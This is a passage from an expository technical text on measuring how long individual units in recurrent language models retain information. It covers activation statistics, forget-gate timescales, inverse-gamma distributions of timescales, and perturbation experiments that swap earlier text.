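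Chada saw the same pattern in Yelp reviews, where the largest changes typically came after a full stop. Between these changes, the unit could keep its value despite isolated words of the opposite sentiment. It stayed positive in one favourable review despite "expensive" and "disappoint". In an unfavourable one, it turned negative at phrases like "not a good", "slow" and "loud", and a passing mention of "some good pie" did not make it positive again. In another review, it stayed positive through clearly negative passages, and Chada could not identify why.

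This unit is slow by the measure of activation persistence, at least for a model that reads bytes. It often keeps roughly the same value for a sentence or longer, while the letters change at every step. But even a value that lasts for several sentences may not represent the whole review. In one failure that Chada reports, the review begins with sarcasm, continues with complaints, and ends by praising a different restaurant. The unit responds to the sarcasm as if it were praise, then responds to the complaints, but is positive again at the end.

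Radford and colleagues suspected a general problem of this kind because their model did relatively worse on long documents than on single sentences. They thought it was probably focusing on the last few sentences. Its accuracy on Yelp also plateaued, rising by little more than one point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on short word sequences. Forgetting is only one possible cause of the plateau. Radford and colleagues also note that a model learns little about hospitality or atmosphere from Amazon reviews, and that a linear classifier on a fixed representation eventually stops improving.

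Donnelly and Roegiest tested the influence of the ending more directly by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of each test review. With classifiers that used the values of all the units after the last byte, adding "Wonderful" lowered accuracy on the Stanford sentences from 91.76% to 52.17%. On IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long, accuracy fell only from 92.28% to 91.16% with one added word, but to 50.30% with ten. Classifiers that used each unit's average over the whole review lost much less accuracy, and still scored 89.73% on IMDB with ten words added.

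The averages also helped on ordinary IMDB reviews. Combining them with the final state raised accuracy from 92.28% to 93.86%, although it brought no gain on the three short collections. This suggests that the final state has lost some useful information from earlier in a long review. The loss is small, perhaps because reviewers tend to repeat their opinion. That could also be why Chada found that the reviews the unit got wrong were about as long as the ones it got right.

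A unit can be slow when measured in bytes and still depend mostly on the last few sentences. Suppose that sentences are 100 bytes long and that the unit adds one sentiment score at the end of each, keeping half of its value from one sentence end to the next. Its forget gate would average about 0.993 per byte, which gives a representational timescale of 144 bytes, much longer than a word. In a long review, the last three sentences would still account for about 88% of the total weight, and a sentence ten places back would have almost none.

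These numbers are invented, because Radford and colleagues did not compute a timescale for the unit. Its response to the added words doesn't reveal one either, because a unit that forgot nothing would also change sign if the new words added more than the earlier text had built up. Researchers would have to measure the unit's processing or representational timescale directly to find out how long it remembers.

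## Measuring speed from recorded activations and gates

A coloured trace can make a unit look slow, but it doesn't measure how slow the unit is, and nobody can compare thousands of units by eye. Researchers therefore rank all the units in a network by a score computed from each unit's recorded values or gates. Scores computed from the values measure activation persistence, while the representational timescale is computed from the forget gate.

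### Statistics of a trace

Suppose two units read the same ten tokens and take these values:

- steady unit: 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −0.7, −0.8, −0.9, −0.9, −0.8
- jumpy unit: 0.8, −0.7, −0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, −0.9, 0.8, −0.8

The two traces contain the same ten values in different orders, so they have the same average (0) and the same spread. Any difference in speed must come from the order.

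The simplest statistic is the mean change per token, the average size of the nine steps between neighbouring values. Another is the share of steps at which the value changes sign. A run is a stretch of tokens without a sign change, and its average length is a third measure. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ compares each value with the one $k$ tokens later:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)(x_{t+k} - \bar x)}{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)^2}$$

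Here $\bar x$ is the average of the trace. The result is near 1 if values $k$ tokens apart tend to lie on the same side of the average, and negative if they tend to lie on opposite sides.

| Statistic | Steady unit | Jumpy unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change per token | 0.22 | 1.29 |
| Sign changes | 1 of 9 steps | 7 of 9 steps |
| Average run | 5 tokens | 1.25 tokens |
| Autocorrelation at lag 1 | 0.76 | −0.47 |

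All four measures agree here, but they can easily disagree. If we multiply the jumpy trace by 0.1, its mean change falls to 0.13 and it seems slower than the steady unit. If we instead add 1 to each of its values, it never changes sign and has a single run of ten tokens. Neither operation affects the autocorrelation, which subtracts the average and divides by the spread.

The autocorrelation depends on the lag. For the steady unit it is 0.76 at lag 1 but −0.50 at lag 5, where every value before the switch is paired with one after it. The mean change is a poor summary of the steady unit's steps. It is 0.22, but one step is 1.4 and the others are at most 0.1. Ten tokens are also far too few to tell whether the steady unit usually holds a value for five tokens or for fifty, since it switches only once in this text.

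A frequency spectrum describes a trace at many speeds at once, by writing it as a sum of waves. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, used the discrete cosine transform, which gives the strength of wave $k$ in a trace of $N$ values as

$$f_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{N}\Big(n+\frac12\Big)k\Big]$$

Wave 0 is constant, and wave $k$ repeats every $2N/k$ tokens. In the invented traces, wave 1 repeats every 20 tokens, so it falls from its peak to its trough over ten tokens. Wave 1 accounts for 86% of the steady unit's variance and 1% of the jumpy unit's.

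Tamkin and colleagues applied the transform to BERT, a transformer that sees a whole passage at once and learns to fill in missing words. They took the trace of each of its 768 output units across a passage, kept only the waves in one of five bands, and turned the result back into a trace. Then they trained classifiers on the filtered values. The fastest band was the best of the five for classifying parts of speech, but the unfiltered traces were better still. The slowest band was best for classifying a document's topic, and much better than the unfiltered traces, so fast variation seems to make the topic harder to detect. The middle band was best for classifying the type of utterance in a conversation, such as an apology.

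Tamkin and colleagues give the wrong periods for these bands. They say wave 8 in a 512-token passage has a period of 32 tokens, but by the formula it repeats every 128. They associate their middle band with sentences and periods of 8 to 32 tokens, but it covers periods of about 31 to 114. These errors don't change the order of the bands.

The spectrum suggests that "slow" and "fast" may be the wrong labels for some units. A trace can drift with the topic and also jump at every word, and a single score would average the two. The BERT experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because each classifier used all 768 traces and could have drawn topic from some units and parts of speech from others. BERT also carries no state from token to token, so a slow wave in one of its traces isn't evidence of slow forgetting.

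### Testing a cell with an artificial input

A trace depends on the text as well as the unit. A unit that rarely changes may do so only because what it responds to is rare in the text. Engineers avoid this problem by feeding a system a standard signal, and Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) did the same with single LSTM cells in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*.

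Researchers extracted the weights of one cell from a trained network and fed the cell an input that was 0 for the first half of the test and 1 for the second. They measured the cell's settling time, which is the number of steps from this jump until the output stays close to its final value, within what they call a 90% threshold window. Faster cells have shorter settling times. They also fed the cell a sine wave and recorded the size and frequency of the response.

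Their networks classified handwritten digits pixel by pixel, forecast stock prices and carbon dioxide levels, and predicted protein structure. None of these four tasks involved ordinary text. In a 64-cell digit network reading a "6", the cells with short settling times responded almost at once and the others somewhat later, which is at least a rough check on the measure. Average settling times in the 128-cell networks ranged from 5.6 to 8.0 steps. The comparison between tasks is unreliable, though, because the paper's text describes the protein network as the fastest of the four, while its table lists that network with the longest average settling time.

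Hasani and colleagues also removed cells one at a time and ranked them by size of response. In the digit and carbon dioxide networks, cells with large responses mattered more to the output, whereas in the protein network no single cell made much difference. They did not determine whether slow cells matter more than fast ones.

It is also hard to tell from a cell's settling time how long it remembers. Suppose a cell has a constant forget gate of 0.9 and a fully open output gate, and that after the jump it adds 0.01 at every step. Its stored value climbs towards 0.1 and takes 22 steps to come within 10% of it. If the cell adds 1 at every step instead, the stored value climbs towards 10 and again takes 22 steps to come within 10%. But the output is the tanh of the stored value, and it reaches 0.96 after only 2 steps. The settling time therefore drops from 22 steps to 2, although the cell forgets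 at the same rate in both cases.

### Counting open and closed gates

In an LSTM, researchers can record the gates themselves. Karpathy and colleagues did this for their character models and measured the fraction of time each gate was left-saturated (below 0.1) or right-saturated (above 0.9).

Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells worked as nearly perfect integrators, which keep their old value and add to it. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell was purely feed-forward, computing its value afresh from the current input at every character. No output gate stayed open or shut throughout, so every cell's effect on the rest of the network varied over time.

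In the upper two layers of a three-layer LSTM, gates were often nearly open or nearly shut, while those in the first layer were in between most of the time. Karpathy and colleagues found the same pattern in all of their models and could not explain it. In their GRU, the first layer seemed to make little use of its previous state, since its update gates were rarely set to keep the old value and its reset gates were almost never fully open.

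A threshold of 0.9 is low for a model that reads characters. A gate that stayed at 0.91 would always count as saturated, but it would keep only 15% of a value over 20 characters, or about four words. A gate at 0.999 would keep 98%. Both gates would be counted the same way, so "nearly perfect" may overstate how well some of the integrators retain their values.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, repeated the count on a 15-unit GRU that read bracketed sums such as "( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) )" and predicted the answer. In their version of the GRU, an update gate near 1 keeps the old value. Most update gates saturated in only one direction. Some units acted as memory much of the time, and several reset gates were often shut. A few update gates were above 0.9 more of the time when the sums were longer, so the scores of those units depend on which sums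 are used. Hupkes and colleagues describe such counts as hard to interpret.

### From a forget gate to a timescale

The representational timescale replaces these thresholds with a number of tokens. It is based on an argument by Tallec and Ollivier, who considered how a recurrent network would have to handle slower input. If the input takes ten times as long to arrive, each unit should move only a tenth as far at each step, so it has a leak $\alpha$ of 0.1 and keeps 0.9 of its old value. They then imagined that the input stops. In continuous time, and with no connections between units, the state shrinks as $e^{-\alpha t}$, so it lasts for a time on the order of $1/\alpha$.

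Mahto and colleagues worked this out for the LSTM update, $c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$. Suppose that after some token the input is zero, and that neither the forget gate nor the candidate receives anything from the previous hidden state. Only the constant $b_f$ is left in the forget gate, which therefore stays at

$$f = \sigma(b_f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b_f}}$$

If the candidate's own constant is also zero, then $g_t = \tanh(0) = 0$ and the cell adds nothing, whatever its input gate does. The update becomes $c_t = f\,c_{t-1}$, and after $n$ tokens the cell holds

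$$c_n = f^{\,n}c_0 = e^{\,n\log f}\,c_0$$

where log is the natural logarithm. By definition, the value shrinks by a factor of e in $T$ tokens, so $T\log f = -1$. Substituting the formula for $f$ gives

$$T = -\frac{1}{\log f} = \frac{1}{\log(1+e^{-b_f})}$$

| Constant $b_f$ | Forget gate | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.4 tokens |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.2 tokens |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.9 tokens |
| 3 | 0.953 | 20.6 tokens |
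| 5 | 0.993 | 149 tokens |

Once the gate is close to 1, adding 1 to the constant makes the timescale nearly e times as long. Practitioners used to start training with this constant at 1 or 2. According to Tallec and Ollivier, this works well for dependencies of medium length but fails for very long ones. The rule of thumb $1/(1-f)$ gives almost the same timescale for slow units, 10 tokens instead of 9.5 at a gate of 0.9. The relative difference is larger for fast units, with 2 tokens instead of 1.4 at a gate of 0.5.

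The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- no input arrives after the starting point;
- the forget gate never changes;
- the cell writes nothing new;
- nothing the cell sends to other units comes back to it.

A model reading real text violates all four. Theoretical work still uses the simplification as a starting point. For example, *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) analyses networks around a state of zero with no input, where each gate again depends only on its constant.

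For a trained model, Mahto and colleagues recorded the forget gate at every token of a set of 70-word test sequences and put its average into the formula in place of $f$. Unlike using the constant alone, this takes account of the actual input, at least on average.

### Many fast units and a few slow ones

Mahto and colleagues trained a three-layer, word-level LSTM with 2,700 units in total on the Penn Treebank. More than 90% of the units had timescales below 10 words, and the longest timescales were near 150 words. An average gate value of about 0.905 corresponds to a timescale of 10 words, and one of about 0.993 to 150. If we take the measure at face value, most units in this model lose most of what they hold within a sentence or so.

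They had predicted a distribution of roughly this shape from the statistics of language. Henry Lin and Max Tegmark had measured how the mutual information between two tokens, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other, declines with the distance between them. It followed a power law, $t^{-d}$, where $t$ is the distance and $d$ is a constant. If $d$ is 1, the mutual information halves as the distance grows from 10 to 20 tokens, and also halves from 100 to 200.

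A cell with a steady forget gate can't follow such a curve. With a timescale of 10 tokens, it loses 63% of its value between tokens 10 and 20, but more than 99.99% of its remaining value between tokens 100 and 200. A population of cells can come close, for example if 1,000 cells have a timescale of 1 token, 100 have a timescale of 10 tokens, and 10 have a timescale of 100 tokens.

| Tokens since the value was written | Average share kept, whole population | Share kept by a unit with a timescale of 10 |
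|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 90% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.33% | 0.0045% |

The population average falls by a factor of about 10 over the first interval and about 12 over the second, while a power law with $d = 1$ would fall by exactly 10 over each. The fast units contribute most to the average at short distances. Once their values have faded, the few slow units supply nearly all of it, so the average decays more and more slowly.

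To find the exact mix, we need a distribution of timescales $P(T)$ for which the average of $e^{-t/T}$ is a power law. Mahto and colleagues started from the definition of the gamma function, $\Gamma(d)=\int_0^\infty u^{d-1}e^{-u}\,du$. Substituting $u = t/T$ and rearranging gives

$$t^{-d} = \frac{1}{\Gamma(d)}\int_0^\infty T^{-d-1}\,e^{-t/T}\,dT$$

This is already a mix of exponentials, in which a timescale $T$ has the weight $T^{-d-1}$. But these weights grow without limit as $T$ approaches 0, so they can't be probabilities. The cause is that $t^{-d}$ itself is infinite at a distance of 0. Since distances of less than one word don't matter, we can write $t = s + 1$ and let $s$ start from 0:

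$$(s+1)^{-d} = \int_0^\infty \frac{T^{-d-1}e^{-1/T}}{\Gamma(d)}\;e^{-s/T}\,dT$$

The fraction under the integral is now the density of an inverse gamma distribution with shape $\alpha = d$ and scale 1. This distribution peaks at short timescales and has a long tail, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives more slow units.

Mahto and colleagues compared the measured timescales with inverse gamma distributions of different shapes and with a narrow bell curve, which would mean that all units have nearly the same timescale. They judged each fit by the largest gap between the measured and theoretical cumulative distributions. For the Penn Treebank model, an inverse gamma distribution with $\alpha = 1.4$ fitted best. Under this distribution, about 97% of units should have timescales below 10 words, and about two of 2,700 should exceed 150 words. Both figures agree well with the measurements.

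As a control, they trained the same network on the same amount of artificial text. They generated this text by drawing each word at random according to how often it follows the previous word in the Penn Treebank, so only the current word helps to predict the next one. The narrow bell curve fitted this model better, centred on 0.5 tokens, which corresponds to an average forget gate of 0.14. The slow units in the original model therefore come from the order of words in real English, not from the design of the network or the frequencies of words and word pairs.

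The evidence for a power law in particular is weaker. Text in which the influence of a word faded exponentially over 20 words might also produce a few slow units, so such a control would be a harder test of the theory. The comparison also covers only two families of distribution, and many others have a peak and a long tail. Mahto and colleagues picked the value 1.4 because it fits the units best, and did not derive it from the text. When they fixed the timescales of a layer before training, they settled on a shape of 0.56, which gives many more slow units, so the mix that training produces may not be the best for prediction.

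The theory also assumes that every unit contributes equally. In a real network, output weights may differ between units, so a few slow units with large weights could carry more long-range information than their number suggests.

### Why an average gate can mislead

A forget gate's average doesn't show how the gate varies over time. Suppose one unit's gate is 0.9 at every token, and another's repeatedly stays at 1 for nine tokens and drops to 0 on the tenth. Both gates average 0.9, so both units get a timescale of 9.5 tokens.

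If both units store a value just after the resetting unit has reset, the steady unit loses it gradually and has 39% left after nine tokens, while the resetting unit still has all of it. At the tenth token, the steady unit drops to 35% and the resetting unit drops to zero. We would expect a unit that tracks a clause or a quotation to behave like the resetting unit, holding a value until a definite moment and then clearing it.

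The reason is that forget gates multiply. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, expanded the LSTM update to show what a cell holds at token $t$:

$$c_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t}\Big(i_j\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k\Big)\,g_j$$

The cell is a weighted sum of all the candidates so far. Each candidate's weight is the input gate at its own token times every forget gate since. A single forget gate of 0 therefore erases everything before it, even if all the others are 1.

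We can use this product to calculate how much of a value remains after a given number of tokens, averaged over every point where the unit could have stored it. The table adds a third pattern, in which the gate is 0 for ten tokens and then 1 for the next ninety.

| Forget gate | Timescale from the average gate | Kept after 5 tokens | Kept after 20 tokens | Kept after 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
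| always 0.9 | 9.5 tokens | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0 at every tenth token, otherwise 1 | 9.5 tokens | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 for ten tokens, then 1 for ninety | 9.5 tokens | 86% | 71% | 41% |

The timescale of 9.5 is a fair guide to how long values can last in the unit that resets at every tenth token, but it's far too low for the unit with long open stretches, which can hold a value for ninety tokens. Averaging the logarithms of the gates matches the product better, but it would give both units that reset a timescale of 0, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

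A survival curve like the rows of this table would avoid the problem, and it needs only the gate values that Mahto and colleagues already recorded. The problem is smaller for their slowest units, because an average gate of 0.993 allows at most one complete reset in about 150 words. Such a unit must keep most of its value most of the time. But a unit with a timescale of 10 words could be any of the three in the table.

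The formula of Levy and colleagues also shows that a unit's contents depend on its input gate as well as its forget gate. A unit with a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 retains its contents very well but stores hardly anything. Its long timescale would be correct but of little use to the model.

### Memory outside the forget gate

Even the exact product of the gates doesn't capture information that leaves a cell and returns to it through other units. The evidence is mixed on how much this matters in a language model.

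Levy and colleagues removed these return routes from word-level LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank. They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Lower perplexity is better.

| Version of the LSTM | Perplexity, medium model | Perplexity, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| Candidate computed from the current word only | 80.5 | 76.0 |
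| Candidate and all gates computed from the current word only | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 |

In the third version, a cell is connected to the past only through its own forget gate, so the product of the gate's values over time is exactly the share of an old value that the cell keeps. In this form, the medium model performs as well as the standard LSTM and the large one only moderately worse, so a language model can manage with this kind of memory alone. A standard LSTM may not rely on it alone, though, because it also has return routes and may learn to use them.

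Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, looked for such effects in trained networks. They dropped the assumption that the input stops, and asked how much the present state would change if an earlier state had been slightly different, rather than following the stored value. Without connections between units, the answer is again the product of the forget gates, whatever the later input is. The timescale therefore doesn't need the first and third assumptions in the list above, but it still requires steady gates and no return routes.

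If forget gates alone set the timescale, the influence of earlier inputs on the final error should shrink exponentially with distance. Researchers measured this influence in an LSTM on images read pixel by pixel and on sensor recordings of people moving, and in a simpler network with fixed leaks on the sensor recordings. The influence shrank exponentially in networks with random starting weights, but not after training.

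Ohno and Kumagai conclude that the connections between units have an effect too large to ignore in trained networks. Their best evidence is the simpler network, because its leak is the same at every step and can't cause the departure from the exponential pattern. In the LSTM, forget gates that reset at certain inputs would also break the pattern, as would input gates that let in some pixels and block others, even if nothing returned to a cell through another unit.

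## Changing the earlier text to see how long each unit is affected

An experiment can measure both the memory kept in a unit's own cell and the memory that reaches the unit through other units. The researcher runs the model on two texts that begin differently and then continue identically. A recurrent model computes its state from the text alone, so any difference in a unit's values during the identical part must come from the different beginnings. The number of tokens this difference lasts measures how long the unit's memory lasts.

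If primes mark the second run, the difference in an LSTM cell at token $t$ is

$$c_t - c'_t = \big(f_t\,c_{t-1} - f'_t\,c'_{t-1}\big) + \big(i_t\,g_t - i'_t\,g'_t\big)$$

Suppose that in both runs the forget gate is 0.9 at every token and the cell adds the same amounts, so the second bracket is zero. If the two beginnings leave the cell at 0.8 and −0.4, the difference of 1.2 shrinks by 10% per token and is below half its original size after 7 tokens. The amounts added during the shared text change both values equally, so they don't affect the difference. In this simple case the processing timescale is always about 0.69 times the representational timescale, because a steady decay reaches one half sooner than 1/e.

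In a real LSTM, the gates and the candidate also depend on the previous hidden state, so the second bracket can be nonzero even when the current token is the same. The result therefore includes memory from other units, but the experiment doesn't show where that memory is stored.

This method also misses anything the two beginnings share. If neither contains an opening quotation mark, a unit that tracks quotations has the same value in both runs and seems to have stored nothing.

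### One wrong character

In *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hermans and Schrauwen (2013) tested how long a single typo affects each layer of a network. Their networks predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, using five layers of about 700 simple recurrent units without gates. The lowest layer read the characters, and each of the others read the hidden state of the layer below. They ran a trained network on two copies of a passage and, after 100 characters, replaced one character in one copy with a random one. At every later character, they measured the Euclidean distance between each layer's hidden states in the two runs. They averaged the results over 50,000 passages.

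In one version of the network, all five layers contributed directly to the prediction. The effect of the typo disappeared quickly from the lower three layers and lasted longer in the upper two. In another version, where only the top layer contributed directly, the effect faded fairly quickly from the lower two layers and very slowly from the upper three, at almost the same rate in all three.

Hermans and Schrauwen attribute this second pattern to their training method. They added the layers one at a time, so the middle layers learned to keep information for a long time while they were at the top. But the lower two layers were also each at the top for a while and still ended up fast, so the explanation is incomplete. They spent less time there, which may be part of the reason.

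Stacking layers should by itself make the higher ones somewhat slower, because each layer adds its own fading memory to that of the layer below. But the layers differed far less in an untrained network than in the trained ones, so most of the difference comes from training.

A distance for a whole layer can hide its slowest units. For example, the typo might at first change all 706 units in a layer by the same amount. If 700 of them then immediately returned to the values they would have had without the typo, and the other six kept their full difference permanently, the distance would drop to about 9% of its initial value (√(6/706)), and most readers of the curve would call the layer fast.

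### How much earlier text the whole network uses

The same approach can measure how long earlier text affects a model's predictions. Hermans and Schrauwen replaced the first 100 characters of a passage with text from elsewhere and measured how much worse the network predicted the original text that followed. Both five-layer networks took longer to recover than a single-layer network with about the same number of weights, which indicates that they used a longer stretch of context.

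Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured the length of that stretch in word-level LSTMs. They gave a trained model only the last $n$ words before each word it had to predict, and compared its predictions with those it made from all the preceding text. Perplexity was within about 1% of its full-context value at 150 words on the Penn Treebank and at 250 words on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They summarise the range as about 200 tokens. Changing the model's size or training settings changed its overall perplexity but not this range.

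The model doesn't retain all 200 words in the same detail. When Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled the words inside a 20-word window, predictions got much worse only if the window covered the most recent 20 words, about the length of a sentence. Shuffling everything more than 50 words back made no difference. Replacing those distant words with a random passage made predictions worse, so the model still had some information about which words had occurred, though not about their order. Khandelwal and colleagues describe this information as a rough semantic field or topic.

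Even the identity of a particular distant word seems to be lost. When a word had already appeared in the text, but only more than 50 words earlier, replacing the earlier occurrence with another word did not affect how well the model predicted the repetition, whereas deleting all the distant text did. This fits with Karpathy and colleagues' work, which did not find much reuse of names like "Mary".

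The range also depends on the word being predicted. The model needs only about the last 10 words to predict determiners such as "the", and about 50 to predict words that occur at least 800 times in the training text. For rarer words, context more than 200 words back still helps.

This study's LSTM has the same design as the one in which Mahto and colleagues found that more than 90% of units had representational timescales below 10 words. The two findings are compatible if a small minority of slow units carries information about the topic, perhaps with help from the connections between units. Measuring the model's predictions can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish between units.

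Old text can have a lasting effect on a model's predictions and make them worse, so it matters that Khandelwal and colleagues also measured whether old text helps. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) defines "effective remembrance" as the distance between a model's predictions with the full text and its predictions without the earliest part. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A version of Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, scored high even for the first tokens of an 8,192-token passage. This was a fault, because the models that depended so heavily on their first tokens were the ones whose predictions got worse on long texts. A little extra training that started from the final states of other texts corrected both problems.

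### Swapping the first half of a sentence

Chien and colleagues applied the test to individual units. They took the method from neuroscience. Chien and Honey had played the same part of a story to two groups of people after different openings, and measured how long each brain region took to respond similarly in both groups. Chien and colleagues' main language model is a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia sentences.

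Chien and colleagues chose 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* that contain ", and", with more than 10 words before it and more than 25 after it. Because the model had not been trained on novels, they kept only sentences with an average perplexity below 200. They ran the model on each original sentence and on 30 altered versions, each of which replaced everything before the ", and" with a random passage of more than 10 words from elsewhere in the book. At each word of the shared part, they took the absolute difference between a unit's value in the original and in an altered version, then averaged these differences over all versions and sentences.

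This gives one falling curve per unit. To each curve they fitted a logistic function,

$$Y(x) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(x-x_0)}} + d$$

where $x$ is the number of shared words read so far. For a falling curve $k$ is negative, $L$ is the height of the drop, $x_0$ is its midpoint, and $d$ is the level at which the curve flattens out. Unlike an exponential, this curve can stay level for a while before it falls. The timescale is the time the curve takes to complete half its drop, for which the paper prints

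$$\text{timescale} = \left\lceil\, Y^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Y(0) - Y(24)}{2}\right)\right\rceil$$

The outer brackets mean rounding up. $Y(0)$ is the difference at the start of the shared text and $Y(24)$ the difference 24 words later.

The printed formula uses half the difference between $Y(0)$ and $Y(24)$, but the midpoint of the drop is half their sum. The two are close only if the curve ends near zero. Suppose a unit's difference starts at 0.10 and falls exponentially towards 0.03, with a time constant of 5 words.

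| Target value | In this example | Words needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the drop, $(Y(0)+Y(24))/2$ | 0.065 | 3.4 |
| Half the starting value, $Y(0)/2$ | 0.050 | 6.3 |
| Printed formula, $(Y(0)-Y(24))/2$ | 0.035 | 13.5 |

If a unit still has more than a third of its initial difference after 24 words, its curve never falls to the printed target within the measured stretch. The formula may contain a misprint. The paper's definition of $Y^{-1}$ doesn't work as printed either. It uses the largest $t$ at which a falling curve is below the target, but the curve stays below the target once it gets there, so there is no largest $t$.

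The midpoint has its own weakness, because a difference that quickly drops from 0.10 to 0.09 and then stays there would get a short timescale even though the unit has kept 90% of it. These problems don't affect fast units, whose curves end near zero. For slow units, the ranking by timescale is probably more reliable than the exact timescales in words.

### Most units lose the earlier text within three words

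Chien and colleagues measured only the top layer's units. In the word model, about 70% of the 635 units they could score had processing timescales below 3 words, and about 13% had timescales above 7. Some of the slowest units still showed a large difference after more than 20 shared words. Two units known to track grammatical number had timescales of about 3 words, and one that follows sentence structure had a timescale of about 7.

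These proportions are close to those Mahto and colleagues obtained from forget gates. Fewer than 10% of their units had a representational timescale above 10 words, which corresponds to a processing timescale of about 7 words if decay is steady. The agreement only loosely supports either measure, because the models and training texts differed and Mahto and colleagues counted units in all three layers.

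Chien and colleagues also tested the character model that Hahn and Baroni had trained on Wikipedia text without spaces. They used the same 77 sentences, each with 25 replacement beginnings. More than 63% of the 1,012 units had timescales below 3 characters, and fewer than 15% had timescales above 10. In the slowest unit, the difference took 50 characters to fall by half. At 4.6 characters per word, 10 characters is about two words and 50 is about 11.

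The scores leave out 15 units in the word model and 12 in the character model. The logistic curve did not fit six of these. The other 21 either showed no difference even before the shared text began, or showed one that grew afterward. A growing difference may not be noise, because we would expect one in a unit that receives old information from another unit some words later. A single falling curve can't describe that. A unit with no difference may respond to something that none of the chosen beginnings contained. The exclusions hardly affect the overall results. Even if all 15 missing units in the word model were slow, the share above 7 words would rise only from 13% to about 15%.

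Chien and colleagues also found a small group of slow units among many fast ones in two smaller networks they trained, a GRU with 650 units per layer and an LSTM with 100. The GRU had fewer slow units after about 10 of its 30 passes through the training text than at the end, so slow units seem to form gradually during training.

### Checks with other texts and other beginnings

The ranking of units by timescale is fairly stable within sentences, even when the text or the cut point changes. Chien and colleagues repeated the measurement on 500 sentences from Wikipedia instead of the novel, and the timescales correlated with the original ones at $r = 0.82$. They also cut Wikipedia sentences after the 15th word instead of at ", and". These timescales correlated with those from the usual cut at $r = 0.83$, although a few units became much faster or slower.

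They then shuffled the words of each beginning instead of replacing it with a different passage. Most units had similar timescales either way. A subset, including almost all the slow units, had longer timescales when the beginning was a different passage.

Chien and colleagues conclude that most units store the presence of individual words, and that the subset needs coherent text to hold information for long. Neither conclusion follows directly from the timescales. If a unit stored only which words had occurred, shuffling them would produce no difference, or only a small one because recent words count for more. A timescale describes how fast a difference fades, not how large it is, so finding out what the units store would require comparing the sizes of the differences.

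Khandelwal and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation for the slow units. Replacing the earlier text with a different passage changes both the words and their order, while shuffling it changes only the order. If a unit retains information about word identity longer than information about word order, replacing the text will affect the unit for longer than shuffling will.

### What happens at a full stop

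Chien and colleagues also tested a sentence boundary in place of the comma. They took 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from *Anna Karenina*, replaced the first sentence of each pair with a random one, and measured the units during the second. Most units had timescales near zero, including many whose activations had continued to differ for several words after ", and".

The model appears to discard information when it reads a particular token, much like the invented unit whose gate stays open and then drops to 0. So a slow unit's timescale is not a fixed rate of decay. If a forget gate stayed at 0.95 for every token, a difference would survive a full stop as well as it survives a comma. Chien and colleagues call the loss of information a reset. They did not record the forget gates during resets, so it is unclear whether the cells erase their old values or the network overwrites them with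 new ones that are the same in both runs.

A reset of the units is stronger evidence that the model has discarded the old sentence than any change in its predictions. If every unit in every layer had the same value in both runs, the old sentence could never affect the model again. The measurements cover only the top layer, and a few units kept a difference across the boundary, so they don't show a complete reset.

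This seems to conflict with the finding of Khandelwal and colleagues that their models use 200 tokens of context, which span roughly seven sentences on the Penn Treebank and ten on WikiText-2. A model that discarded nearly everything at each full stop couldn't use that much. The training text probably explains the conflict. Khandelwal and colleagues trained their models on running text, where the topic carries over from one sentence to the next. Chien and colleagues mention that the Wikipedia test set for their model consists of unrelated sentences. If its training sentences were also unrelated, nothing before a full stop helped the model to predict what came after it, so training would have favored a complete reset. The near-zero timescales would then be specific to models trained on isolated sentences. A model trained on whole articles might keep much more, and running the same test on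 one would show whether it does.

However, a network trained on running text does discard some information at full stops. Hermans and Schrauwen tracked the probability that their network assigned to a closing parenthesis. In one example, the network retained information about an open parenthesis across 296 characters, longer than the 250-character passages it had trained on. But when a parenthesis contained several sentences, the probability fell as soon as a full stop appeared. Full stops in abbreviations such as "e.g." and "dr." didn't have this effect, so the network was responding to the end of a sentence and not just to the character. Hermans and Schrauwen observed only the output, so information about the open parenthesis may have remained somewhere in the state.

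Transformers show why that caution is necessary, because their architecture doesn't require them to discard anything at a full stop. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, compared GPT-2's and Qwen2.5's predictions from the last few words with their predictions from 100 words. The gap narrowed sharply once the short stretch reached back past the start of the current sentence, and changed little after that. The effect nearly vanished when they deleted the punctuation mark before the sentence. In English, it was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2 when the boundary was a comma with a conjunction, as in ", and". A cut at ", and" is therefore better for finding slow units than a cut at a full stop.

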